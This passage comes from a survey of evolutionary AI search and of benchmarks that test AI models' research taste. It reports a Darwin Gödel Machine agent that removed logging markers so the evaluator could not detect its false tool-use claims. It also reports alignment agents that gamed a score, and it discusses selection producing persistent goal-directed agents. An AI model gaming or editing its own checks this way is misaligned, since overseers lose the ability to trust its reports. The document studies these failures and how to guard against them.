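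They also found that the search was sometimes drawn to stable but trivial solutions. A function that is zero everywhere, for example, satisfies many inequalities but reveals nothing about them. Such an answer does meet the stated conditions, but the evaluator's author also wanted it to be interesting and hadn't managed to write that down. Georgiev and colleagues say that designing an evaluator to avoid such solutions is key to discovering new results.

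A mismatch between the score and the goal can also be useful. Georgiev and colleagues searched for a way to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score counts the cylinders that touch, but it gives no credit for moving two cylinders closer until they meet. The researchers instead used a continuous score based on the distances between cylinders, and the search was faster and more successful.

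The two scores can disagree about which arrangement is better. Suppose there are seven cylinders, which form 21 pairs. In one arrangement, 20 pairs touch and the last is 1 unit apart, while in another, every pair is 0.01 apart. Counting the touching pairs favours the first arrangement, by 20 to 0. Adding up the gaps, where lower is better, favours the second, with 0.21 against 1. The total gap is a better guide because closing many small gaps at once may be easier than closing the last large one. Whoever chose it needed some idea of how a solution might be reached, so the evaluator includes a little of that person's research taste.

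#### A misplaced absolute value

In 2025, AlphaEvolve improved a bound in a problem about functions that can take negative values, but people had made a mistake in its evaluator. The bound depends on the largest absolute value in a list of numbers calculated from the function. *ThetaEvolve* points out that the evaluator instead took the absolute value of the largest number. For the list 2, 1, −5, the correct result is 5, but the evaluator gives 2.

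AlphaEvolve had reported an improvement from 1.4581 to 1.4557. With the correct formula, the functions behind both figures score substantially worse, so AlphaEvolve had made progress on a slightly different problem from the stated one. The incorrect formula does no harm in a related problem where the function can't be negative, because both orders of calculation then give the same result. This kind of error is hard to notice because the search still runs smoothly and the score improves as expected.

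*ThetaEvolve* corrected the formula in its own evaluator, but its prompt still gave the language model 1.4557 as the score to beat, which belonged to the other problem. That target was impossible, so a good result could look like a failure.

### Scores that reward a better agent

So far the candidates have been packings, functions and short programs. If the candidate is an AI agent and the score measures how well it does its work, the evaluator rewards whatever makes agents effective.

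The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a clear example. It starts with a simple coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that gives it tools and instructions. In each cycle, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A language model reads a record of how the parent did on the tests and suggests an improvement, and the parent edits its own code to add it. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to become parents, a rule that inspired one in ShinkaEvolve.

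The score was the share of programming tasks that an agent solved. After 80 cycles, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The language model never changed, so the gains came from the software around it, such as better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that produces several solutions and picks the best. A version that always built on the latest agent, without an archive, did worse. A version in which the original agent made all the changes also did worse, which suggests that the better agents were better at making improvements too.

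The researchers wanted agents that were good at improving themselves, and they assumed that an agent that solves more programming tasks will also be better at reprogramming itself. The assumption is reasonable because both are programming, but it came from the researchers and not from the search.

Another experiment was meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. The evaluator checked for markers that the agent's software wrote into its log whenever it used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the evaluator unable to detect the false claims. The agent could do this because the evaluator relied on code that the agent was allowed to edit. A circle program can't interfere with its evaluator in this way if it outputs only a list of numbers.

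#### Organon

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes self-revision further. It describes a single agent that searches for good programs and can rewrite almost everything about how it searches, including how it picks parents, what it remembers, which tools it has, how it directs its helper agents, and how it decides on these changes. The agent works in stretches whose length it sets. After each stretch, it looks at the results and either continues as before, revises itself or stops. It can also undo a revision that didn't help.

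Suppose the search keeps building on one successful family of programs and gains less each time. Organon could write a tool that measures how much effort each family has received and how much it has improved, then change its selection rule to favour neglected families.

Ahmed and colleagues tested Organon on 21 tasks. It came first on all ten programming-contest problems, and its average score on hidden tests was 20.5% higher than that of EvoX, the system that evolves its own selection rule. It was also best on three of four tasks that involved writing fast GPU code, with programs up to 1.67 times as fast as the strongest rival's. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of self-revision from the quality of the agent Organon starts with.

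In Demski's terms, Organon and the Darwin Gödel Machine are close to opposites, although they look alike. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes many agents and selects among them by score. Organon has one agent that goes through the task once and judges its own revisions, so it is a controller that uses selection as a tool. The official evaluator scores only the programs Organon produces, not the agent. Organon can add its own tests, but it can't change the official evaluator or give itself more attempts. A bad revision could therefore waste its budget, but it couldn't raise a poor program's official score.

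In Organon, an agent decides what to try and how, so the results don't support the claim that search can work without something making those choices.

### Can selection without foresight produce agents with goals?

Natural selection has no foresight, but it produced animals that plan. Similarly, an evaluator that rewards success at long and varied tasks might fill an archive with agents that pursue goals, even if the selection rule has none. If so, replacing a goal-directed chooser with a search would still leave goal-directedness in AI research, but in the agents selected rather than in the process that selects them.

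Selection can favour goal-directed candidates only if the search can reach them and they score better than simpler ones. Circle packing allows very little goal-directedness. A program that searches for good layouts beats a fixed list of coordinates, so selection does favour explicit objectives, but planning beyond the 60-second test would gain a program nothing. In software tasks that take hours, however, an agent that makes a plan, notices obstacles and tries another route will usually beat one that gives up.

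The Darwin Gödel Machine meets both conditions, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Its language model had already been trained to follow instructions over many steps. Selection gave that model better tools and procedures, so it made an already goal-directed system more capable rather than creating goal-directedness. The researchers did not measure whether later agents were more persistent in a worrying sense. One could test this by giving early and late agents from the same archive a task, telling them halfway through to stop, and comparing how often they continue.

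Two agents that behave alike in every test also get the same score, even if one is trying to write working software and the other is trying to pass the tests. This will remain so until a test can be passed without working software. Demski adds that a system could push strongly towards the wrong outcome without planning. A controller could do this through a large set of reactions, as a plant grows towards light, with no internal search for an inspector to find.

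This argument limits how much reassurance we can take from Drexler's picture. In his terms, improving a coding agent's benchmark score is a bounded task, and the selection rule that carries it out may have no goals of its own. But the result is a more capable agent, which can be used for unbounded tasks. Whether an evaluator is safe to optimise therefore depends on what the candidates are and what they can affect, as well as on how the search works.

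### What the usual remedies add

The simplest protection is to keep the evaluator where candidates can't reach it. In *ThetaEvolve*, each program saves its solution to a separate file, which an evaluator then reads. The program can't alter the file that contains the evaluator. The same protection would have blocked the removal of the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine if it had also covered the logging code. It doesn't help with a misplaced absolute value, because the protected evaluator would still apply the wrong formula.

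Held-out tests catch candidates that work only on the examples used in the search. When Google used AlphaEvolve to evolve the rule for splitting up matrix multiplications, it gave the system half of a collection of real matrix sizes and checked the result on the other half. But somebody has to decide what to hold out and how different it should be from the search examples. Lange and colleagues evolved agent designs on the 2024 questions of the AIME mathematics competition, then tested the best on the 2023 and 2025 questions. The improvement was smaller on the 2023 questions, perhaps because the language model had already seen them in training, and larger on the 2025 questions. Lange and colleagues took this as a sign that the design works on new questions. But in Gideoni and colleagues' runs, the evolved designs did worse on the 2025 questions than a simple majority vote.

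A held-out test also won't reveal a mistake it shares with the original test. Testing more functions would not have shown the misplaced absolute value, because the evaluator would have scored them all with the same formula. And if people keep revising a system until it passes the held-out test, they are optimizing for that test too.

Using several scores makes it less likely that a flaw in one of them decides the outcome. Novikov and colleagues found that it often improved the result even on the one score they cared about, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the language model more varied examples. They also let users add a language model's rating of qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. But if one program is faster and another is simpler, someone still has to choose between them or set weights to rank them. Keeping every program that no other beats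 on all the scores only postpones that choice until someone has to use one.

People can also inspect the results. Chip designers checked AlphaEvolve's change to Google's circuit. The search had tested a faster version of a routine used in language models only on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that it was correct for every possible input. Anthropic's researchers had to find and disqualify the entries in which their alignment agents had gamed the score. Inspection can catch errors that nobody foresaw, which a fixed test can't be relied on to do. It works best when there are few results and people can read them. If a search produces thousands of long programs a day, most will go unread, and someone has to choose which to inspect. Choosing the highest scorers means inspecting the candidates that selection has already favoured, including those that exploit the evaluator.

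## Tests of research taste in AI models

The more research taste a language model has, the less an evolutionary search using it has to replace. In 2026 several groups tested the judgement of AI models directly. The best model now does better than human experts on fixed problems whose solutions can be scored quickly. Models mostly do worse than people at comparing proposals or finding good questions, although people often disagree about the right answer.

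### Experiments on a fixed problem

For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new AI research tasks. They keep these tasks secret, but they published a similar one that they didn't use. In it, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible. All nine languages count equally, but the collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu pages four or five times. The researcher has to decide whether to do that, how strictly to filter the pages, and which of these choices to test first.

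The model under test only describes experiments and interprets their results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so that differences in programming skill matter less. Each run had 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget. The experts had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field beforehand. The best expert attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

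The main result is a compute multiplier, the GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score divided by the hours the model needs. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. It would be 0.25 if the model took 40 hours to reach a score the expert passed after 10. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare hours at the lower of the two final scores. They take a geometric mean over runs and tasks, so a 4 on one task and a 1 on another average to 2.

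The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but the leading models' final scores after 40 hours, measured against the expert's, doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of speeding up.

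The models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the people who produced the strongest human runs first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This matters little on TasteVal, where the scores have little noise, but the same mistake leads to the optimizer's curse on noisier problems.

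### Taste, or optimising a metric?

One could object that TasteVal measures how well a model optimises a metric, which isn't what most scientists mean by taste. Every task has a validation score that is quick, reliable and closely related to the final score. The political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) make a milder version of this point in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, where they call AI research a much cleaner field than their own.

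The submissions partly support the objection. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of them by whether they followed an existing recipe, combined known parts, changed a known part, or invented something new. None contained an invention, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their official submissions, 20% followed a recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a known part. With 40 hours on one GPU, combining known parts well may be the best use of anyone's time.

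Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of the objection. They warn that the multiplier may be too high because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and real AI research rarely has such a clean measure of progress. Their most useful reply is an experiment that hid the metric on four of the tasks. They told the models that a score existed but not how to calculate it, and gave them no validation data. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. If the drops are real, a ready-made metric helps these models about as much as doubling the computing time.

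Without the metric, both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden test scores poorly. Opus 5.0, the stronger model, was therefore also better at building a measure of progress, which is part of the formulation that people did in nearly all the AlphaEvolve projects.

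The objection is stronger against the name than against the measurement. The experts had the same metric and computing budget, so a model could beat them only by choosing better experiments or learning more from the results, which are the decisions the weak claim is about. The name is misleading when someone applies the number to research as a whole, as Jaffe and Sherburn do in an exercise with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how fast AI might speed up its own development. Replacing the model's usual growth rate with theirs raises from 51% to 88% the chance that improvements in taste alone would cause runaway acceleration. The calculation assumes that problem choice, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves as fast as experimental taste. If it improves more slowly, the 88% is too high, and Jaffe and Sherburn call the result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

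### Judging proposals before anyone runs them

Other tests give the model a written proposal but no chance to try it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, most of which were derived from real proposals in an Anthropic fellowship. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, and could change their scores after discussing disagreements.

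A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs. To estimate how well another expert would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first one. The proposal these researchers scored higher matched the label 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched the label 60% of the time, and the other models ranged down to about 41%, which can't be distinguished from guessing with only 92 pairs.

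Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could think for longer. Many of its remaining errors came from judging proposals by how well they answered their questions. The researchers had instructions not to give much weight to this, and the models saw the same instructions but often did it anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, but on only about a quarter of the other 18. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so part of the gap is a problem with following instructions, not with judging research.

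On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* objected that the people had talked to each other and the models hadn't. One author agreed that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader worked out that each researcher spent only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and thought neither side had been given enough to form a considered opinion.

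Before the discussions and the filters, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, only slightly more often than a coin toss would have. All the proposals came from the same model, so many were probably about equally good, and experts might agree more often on a more varied set. But the 77% applies only to the clearest cases, and most real choices between projects are less clear.

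Experts may find it easier to agree on whether a study could work at all. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They based the correct answers on the conference's reviews and used only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed. On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. With stricter instructions, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones.

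Suppose an automated laboratory has 100 proposals, half of them sound, and uses an average model as a filter.

| Filter | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Standard instructions | 46 | 37 | 55% |
| Strict instructions | 18 | 10 | 64% |

The standard filter cuts the cost of each sound study by about a tenth. The strict one cuts it by over a fifth but rejects most of the sound proposals. Both fall far short of the tenfold improvement that would make expensive research much cheaper. The reviewers had an advantage over the models because they had seen the results. But when Ho and colleagues asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, the models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers considered unsound. The models date from early 2026 or before, and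 some did better than the average. With strict instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 would have approved 33 of the sound proposals and 14 of the unsound ones.

### Choosing a direction

Three more tests come closer to problem choice. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, showed eight models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning paper and asked what the project should do next. One option was the paper's own recommendation, and the other was a recommendation from a similar paper, chosen to be plausible. Each model saw 80 such pairs, drawn from 19 papers, in both orders. The models picked the paper's own recommendation both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, where random guessing would give 25%.

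A small trial suggests that the task is hard for people. Ten participants chose the authors' direction in 61.1% of 95 answers, where guessing would give 50% because each person saw a pair in only one order. Calculated in the same way, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the authors' direction about 76% of the time, though on all 80 pairs rather than the 23 that people saw. This is weak evidence of good taste, because the authors' direction was also closer in meaning to the project description in 64 of the 80 pairs. A program that always picked the closer text would have scored 80%.

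Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct, and one of their examples shows why. It closely resembles Si and colleagues' experiment, in which reinforcement learning raised the average quality of a model's research ideas but not the quality of the best ones. The authors recommended improving the agent that carries out the ideas, so that it could handle more complex ones. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to change the training objective, because the agent already succeeded over 90% of the time and the failure to improve the best ideas was the central problem. Both arguments are reasonable, and settling which approach is better would require trying both.

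The models also often disagreed with the authors on the same pairs. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently chose the option the authors had not chosen. This overlap fits the crowding seen when many agents choose their own projects, and it means asking a second model for its opinion may add little.

#### Comparing whole research communities

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and looked for similar papers that researchers published in 2026. They compared the literature cited and five parts of each idea: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Matches on parts that papers rarely share counted for more. They used how well the 2026 papers matched one another as the human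 level. The agents reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas.

Some of that gap comes from access to newer papers rather than from taste. A researcher who published in August 2026 could have read papers from that January, whereas the agents had nothing later than 2025. Newer models also didn't do better than older ones. On machine-learning systems, with the agents able to read each other's proposals, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 scored 5.95% on ideas and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026 scored 2.32%, compared with 13.56% for the human papers. Either research taste got worse during a year in which almost every other ability improved, or the score partly measures something else. For example, vaguer proposals might match more papers.

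Zhong and colleagues also had experts compare the agents' proposals with published papers without knowing which were which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. Their problems and motivations matched those in human papers much more often than their approaches and plans did, so by this measure the agents were better at finding the problems a field was working on than at finding ways to solve them.

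#### Good designs and weaker questions

Hall and Myers found the reverse in political science. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model wrote 15 proposals after reading summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field and Hall's former adviser. Doctoral students and AI models compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers. They made separate judgments about which design would better answer its question and which question would teach us more.

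The graders preferred GPT-4's design to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but nearly all the leading models released since January 2026 beat him. These models had learned to look for natural experiments, where some accident of law or timing affects one group but not another, instead of just comparing states with and without a policy. However, graders usually found Snyder's questions more valuable than theirs.

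The comparison is demanding because it sets a model's first drafts against the best-known work of a long career. Hall and Myers also found that the human graders did not consistently agree on the quality of questions, and wonder whether the models lack a sense of what matters in political science or whether no stable standard exists for them to meet.

### Ranking experiments that all get run

Most of these tests can't show what would have happened if someone had followed the model's advice. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) addressed this by testing the models' proposals. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. They predicted the results and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile each was to pursue. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, with at most 45 minutes on a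 GPU for each, and three AI models judged the results.

The judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed about two thirds of those 73. So current models can think of worthwhile experiments, and some are much better at it than others.

The agents were less good at choosing among their own ideas. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick, but Kanke couldn't show that it was a better choice than the experiment the agent wrote first. One explanation is that models tend to write their best idea first, in which case their taste would show mostly in the ideas they propose, and ranking would add little.

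At $2 per GPU hour, each experiment cost at most $1.50, so a laboratory could run all five without ranking them for at most $7.50. If the experiments were clinical studies at $1 million each, the laboratory would save $4 million by running only the best one, but it would have to identify that one first. Weak ranking is therefore a minor problem in the kind of research Kanke tested, but a serious one where experiments are expensive.

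### What each yardstick can miss

These tests disagree partly because they define a good choice differently.

| Yardstick | Used in | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The score that the experiments reach | TasteVal | Whether the problem was worth solving, and benefits that appear later or only at a larger scale |
| Expert preferences | TASTE, SnyderBench (Hall and Myers), part of SoundnessBench | Good ideas that most experts underrate, and any choice on which experts disagree |
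| The authors' own next step | Trehan and Chopra | Better steps that the authors overlooked, rejected or kept to themselves |
| Later publications | IdeaTaste | Good directions that nobody took, and studies that failed and were never published |
| AI judges who see the results | rTaste | Faults that the judges share with the models they are judging |

Expert preferences are an imperfect measure of research taste. Kanke recounts an earlier study in which experts rated research ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers had carried the ideas out. Publications are also an imperfect measure, since a field can crowd into a direction because it is fashionable or easy to fund. *TastyBench*, a test from December 2025, measured how quickly papers gathered citations, which its makers suspected was a flawed proxy.

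Good directions that nobody took are the hardest to assess, because a comparison with later publications can't distinguish a brilliant proposal with no human counterpart from a useless one. They are also what one would most want from a search that doesn't depend on human taste. Zhong and colleagues found in their expert review that proposals matching no human paper did worst, and concluded that these were weaker ideas, not missed opportunities. But the experts only predicted whether proposals would succeed, and they may trust familiar approaches more than strange ones.

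The review also concerns the average proposal, but a set of mostly poor proposals would still be worth having if one of them opened a new field. Kanke's results are more encouraging on this point, because running every experiment found 73 that were good and not obvious. But those 73 were small extensions of single papers, and few of the 415 experiments opened a new direction.

### Why the results seem to clash

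Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the human experts on the four TasteVal tasks used to test a hidden metric, when it could see the metric, but it did no better than chance on TASTE. Both results are for the same model, so the difference can't be due to one test being older than the other.

The natural explanation is that TasteVal tests experimental taste and the other tests involve problem choice. Hall and Myers provide the best evidence for this, because the same graders judged both the design and the question of each proposal, and the newest models did well on designs and badly on questions. The explanation also fits a test in which Anthropic showed Claude models the first part of real research sessions and asked what to do next. According to Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, a judge preferred the model's next step to the person's 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for the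 later Mythos Preview. Anthropic had picked moments where the person's choice left room for improvement, and the judge was also a Claude model, so the 64% probably overstates the models' ability, but these factors don't explain the increase as easily.

But the distinction can't explain all the results. The questions in TASTE are about whole proposals, including their methods, so they mix the two kinds of judgement. SoundnessBench is entirely about experimental design, and models did poorly on it. In IdeaTaste, the agents were better at finding a field's problems than at choosing approaches to them, which is the opposite of what the distinction predicts.

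Feedback accounts for some of these exceptions. On TasteVal, a model that makes a poor first choice gets a poor score and has 40 hours to try something else. On TASTE and SoundnessBench, it gives one verdict and gets no feedback. Models may therefore need less foresight on TasteVal than the word "taste" suggests, as long as they respond sensibly to results.

Slow feedback also means that taste takes a long time to develop, especially for choosing projects, according to *My Research Process*, a guide for people learning to do research. In the forum discussion, the author from the TASTE team, much like Wei, expected models to get much better at judging research with clear metrics but was unsure how far that would carry over to research without them.

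Disagreement between people also limits how well a model can do. A model asked to predict which proposal a randomly chosen expert would prefer couldn't do much better than experts do at predicting each other, and on the unfiltered proposals in TASTE that was close to chance. TasteVal has no such ceiling, because a better model can always score higher. Hall and Myers suggest that the value of a political science question may depend partly on a person having chosen it. If so, more training would not help a model pick better questions until somebody decided whose interests the questions should serve.

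## Experiments with learned judges and machine-made objectives

Most research questions have no program that can score an answer in seconds. A search could still work on them if a language model did the scoring and the search selected on its verdicts, as AlphaEvolve selects on the sum of the radii. Language models without special training mostly judged proposals badly in the tests above, so several groups have trained models as judges, using choices that scientists had already made.

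### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used 2.1 million preprints to form 720,341 pairs. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had clearly more citations. Their judge reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. During training, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In the tests, the judge saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times to get credit, so random guessing would score 25%.

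| Test of the 30-billion-parameter judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 pairs from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| 611 pairs of conference submissions, compared by reviewers' scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Physics pairs, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training. A one-point difference on 1,000 pairs could easily be luck, so the training brought a fairly small open model to the level of a leading one, but not clearly beyond it.

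Citations also reflect fame and fashion. Tong and colleagues tested for these effects with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and 245 pairs on closely matched topics. The trained judges still beat the untrained ones by 8 to 12 percentage points, so an author's fame or a popular topic can't explain most of the improvement. But a paper can also attract citations because it uses a fashionable method or supplies a convenient tool, and the judge isn't trained to treat those citations differently. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that some influential papers receive few citations at first.

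They then used a judge to train an idea generator. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers, the generator wrote several follow-up ideas and the judge compared every pair. An idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. With four ideas, for example, one that beats two of the other three gets 0.67.

After training, the larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, by majority vote of three other language models. When Tong and colleagues trained the generator with an untrained model as the judge, it still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement over 50% didn't depend on learning from citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the three graders may share the judge's preferences, so the results are better evidence that a generator can learn to score well with a judge than that its ideas are good.

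Asking scientists would be a more independent check. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They found that models without step-by-step reasoning produced a narrow range of ideas. A judge trained on the same literature might not correct this, because it learns what people have already rewarded.

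### A judge trained on journal decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations for a different reason. Citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige, whereas an editor has to decide before any exist, so they trained their judges on where papers appeared. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its question and theoretical framing, and removed the methods, results, authors and journal. The judge had to predict which of four tiers, set by experts, the journal belonged to.

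In management, the judges trained on 4,479 pitches. The test used 120 pitches from later articles, 30 from each tier.

| Who predicted the tier | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 leading language models, average | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers, average | 31.7% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
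| Best trained judge, a 4-billion-parameter model | 59.2% |

The comparison favours the judge. It was trained on thousands of pitches labelled with the correct tier, while the editors had no such practice. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and the majority vote leaves out 31 pitches on which the experts tied. An editor who found a pitch dull would also be counted as wrong if a top journal had published the article. The result shows that a pitch contains a lot of information about where the article will appear, but it does not show that the judge is better than editors at identifying what is worth studying.

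Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in seven other social sciences, where the best judge's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. They argue that the judges can't be relying on superficial cues, because untrained models would then do well too. This argument is weak because untrained models haven't learned which cues go with which tier, and training can teach them. For example, if a top journal publishes mostly on one topic, a trained judge could predict the tier from the topic.

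Fashion affects these judges as well. A judge trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 rated 46.7% of the recent pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. It also rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional, because the top journals had since become more selective. Judges trained on management averaged only 32% to 38% accuracy in the other fields. The judges therefore learned largely the standard of one field in one period, and Gong and colleagues warn that what they learned may include a bias towards incremental work.

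All the pitches also came from articles that somebody had chosen to write and a journal had accepted. A search would produce many ideas unlike these, and the test can't show how the judge would rate them. The judges' accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields on the tenth of pitches they were most confident about. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest letting a judge handle the clear cases and sending the rest to people. That could save editors a lot of time, but the judges' confident ratings may be less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of ideas.

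### A judge for one researcher

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate judge for each of five raters (two doctoral students and three language models) instead of looking for a standard shared by a whole field. Each rater scored 2,000 ideas written in response to 400 real research requests. The judge trained on a rater's own scores always predicted that rater's preferences best.

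For the first student, the student's own judge ordered 76.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.7% for the other student's judge and 54% to 67% for the judges trained on language models' scores. For the second student, the figures were 80.0%, 74.6% and 46% to 62%. The students therefore seem to have had more in common with each other than with the models, although the judges trained on models' scores also received a literature review, which may explain some of the gap.

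Gu and colleagues then trained a small idea generator for each rater, using that rater's judge. The students compared its ideas with those of the older model GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. One student preferred the tailored idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30, for a combined 36 of 60. Random choices would produce a total at least that high about one time in 13, so this is only weak evidence that the tailoring worked for people.

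Gu and colleagues also worried that the generator would earn high scores from its judge with polished writing or claims about experiments that nobody had run. They had one model rewrite each idea in neutral language before the judge saw it, and another deduct points for faults such as unsupported claims and impractical studies. They then tested the system for one of the language-model raters with each part removed. The rater preferred the full system's ideas to those produced without the deductions in 69 of 76 pairs, and to those produced without the personal judge in 51 of 76, so general quality control mattered more than the rater's individual taste.

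A personal judge avoids the influence of fame on citations, but its taste clearly comes from one person, and it copies that person's blind spots.

### Interestingness as an evaluator

Lehman and Stanley left open how novelty search could tell interesting results from merely new ones. They later proposed one answer with Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune in *OMNI* (Zhang et al., 2023). The four argue that any formula for interestingness will fail once a search optimises it, as Goodhart's law predicts. They suggest asking a language model instead, because it was trained on a vast amount of text in which people write about what they find interesting or boring.

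OMNI chooses the tasks on which an AI agent trains. It first measures learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate on a task has recently changed. This filters out tasks that the agent has mastered or can't yet learn. A language model then predicts, from a list of what the agent can already do, which remaining tasks people would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the chance of picking a task by 0.001 if the model predicts that people would find it boring.

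One experiment in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, used 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. An agent that picked tasks at random would choose an interesting one only 1.3% of the time. If a measure of learning progress removed all the hard tasks and scored the others equally, that share would rise to 14%. Adding a perfect filter for boring tasks would raise it to over 99%.

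OMNI outperformed both random choice and learning progress alone in Crafter and in two other simulated worlds. But the researchers decided which Crafter tasks were interesting, and made the boring ones by changing the numbers in those tasks. The experiment therefore tested whether the language model could recognise a distinction most people would find obvious, which is much easier than choosing between two unfamiliar research programmes.

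OMNI's standard for what is interesting comes partly from the people who wrote the model's training text and partly from the researchers, whose prompt asks for "interestingly different skills" and includes examples of good choices. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model write new tasks as code. It then retrieves the most similar tasks from its archive and has a model judge whether the new one is interesting compared with them. This comparison helps reject near copies, which plain novelty search would keep if they differed on the chosen measurements. But the archive contains only what the system has already made, so the judgment of what is worthwhile still has to come from the model.

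### Automated reviewers of whole papers

A judge can also rate a finished study. The AI Scientist, which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, proposed ideas in three areas of machine learning, ran the experiments, wrote papers and had an automated reviewer assess them. A second version used a branching search to explore several lines of experiment. One of its papers became the first written entirely by AI to pass peer review at a workshop. A later system called FARS produced more than 100 papers at a reported cost of $104,000.

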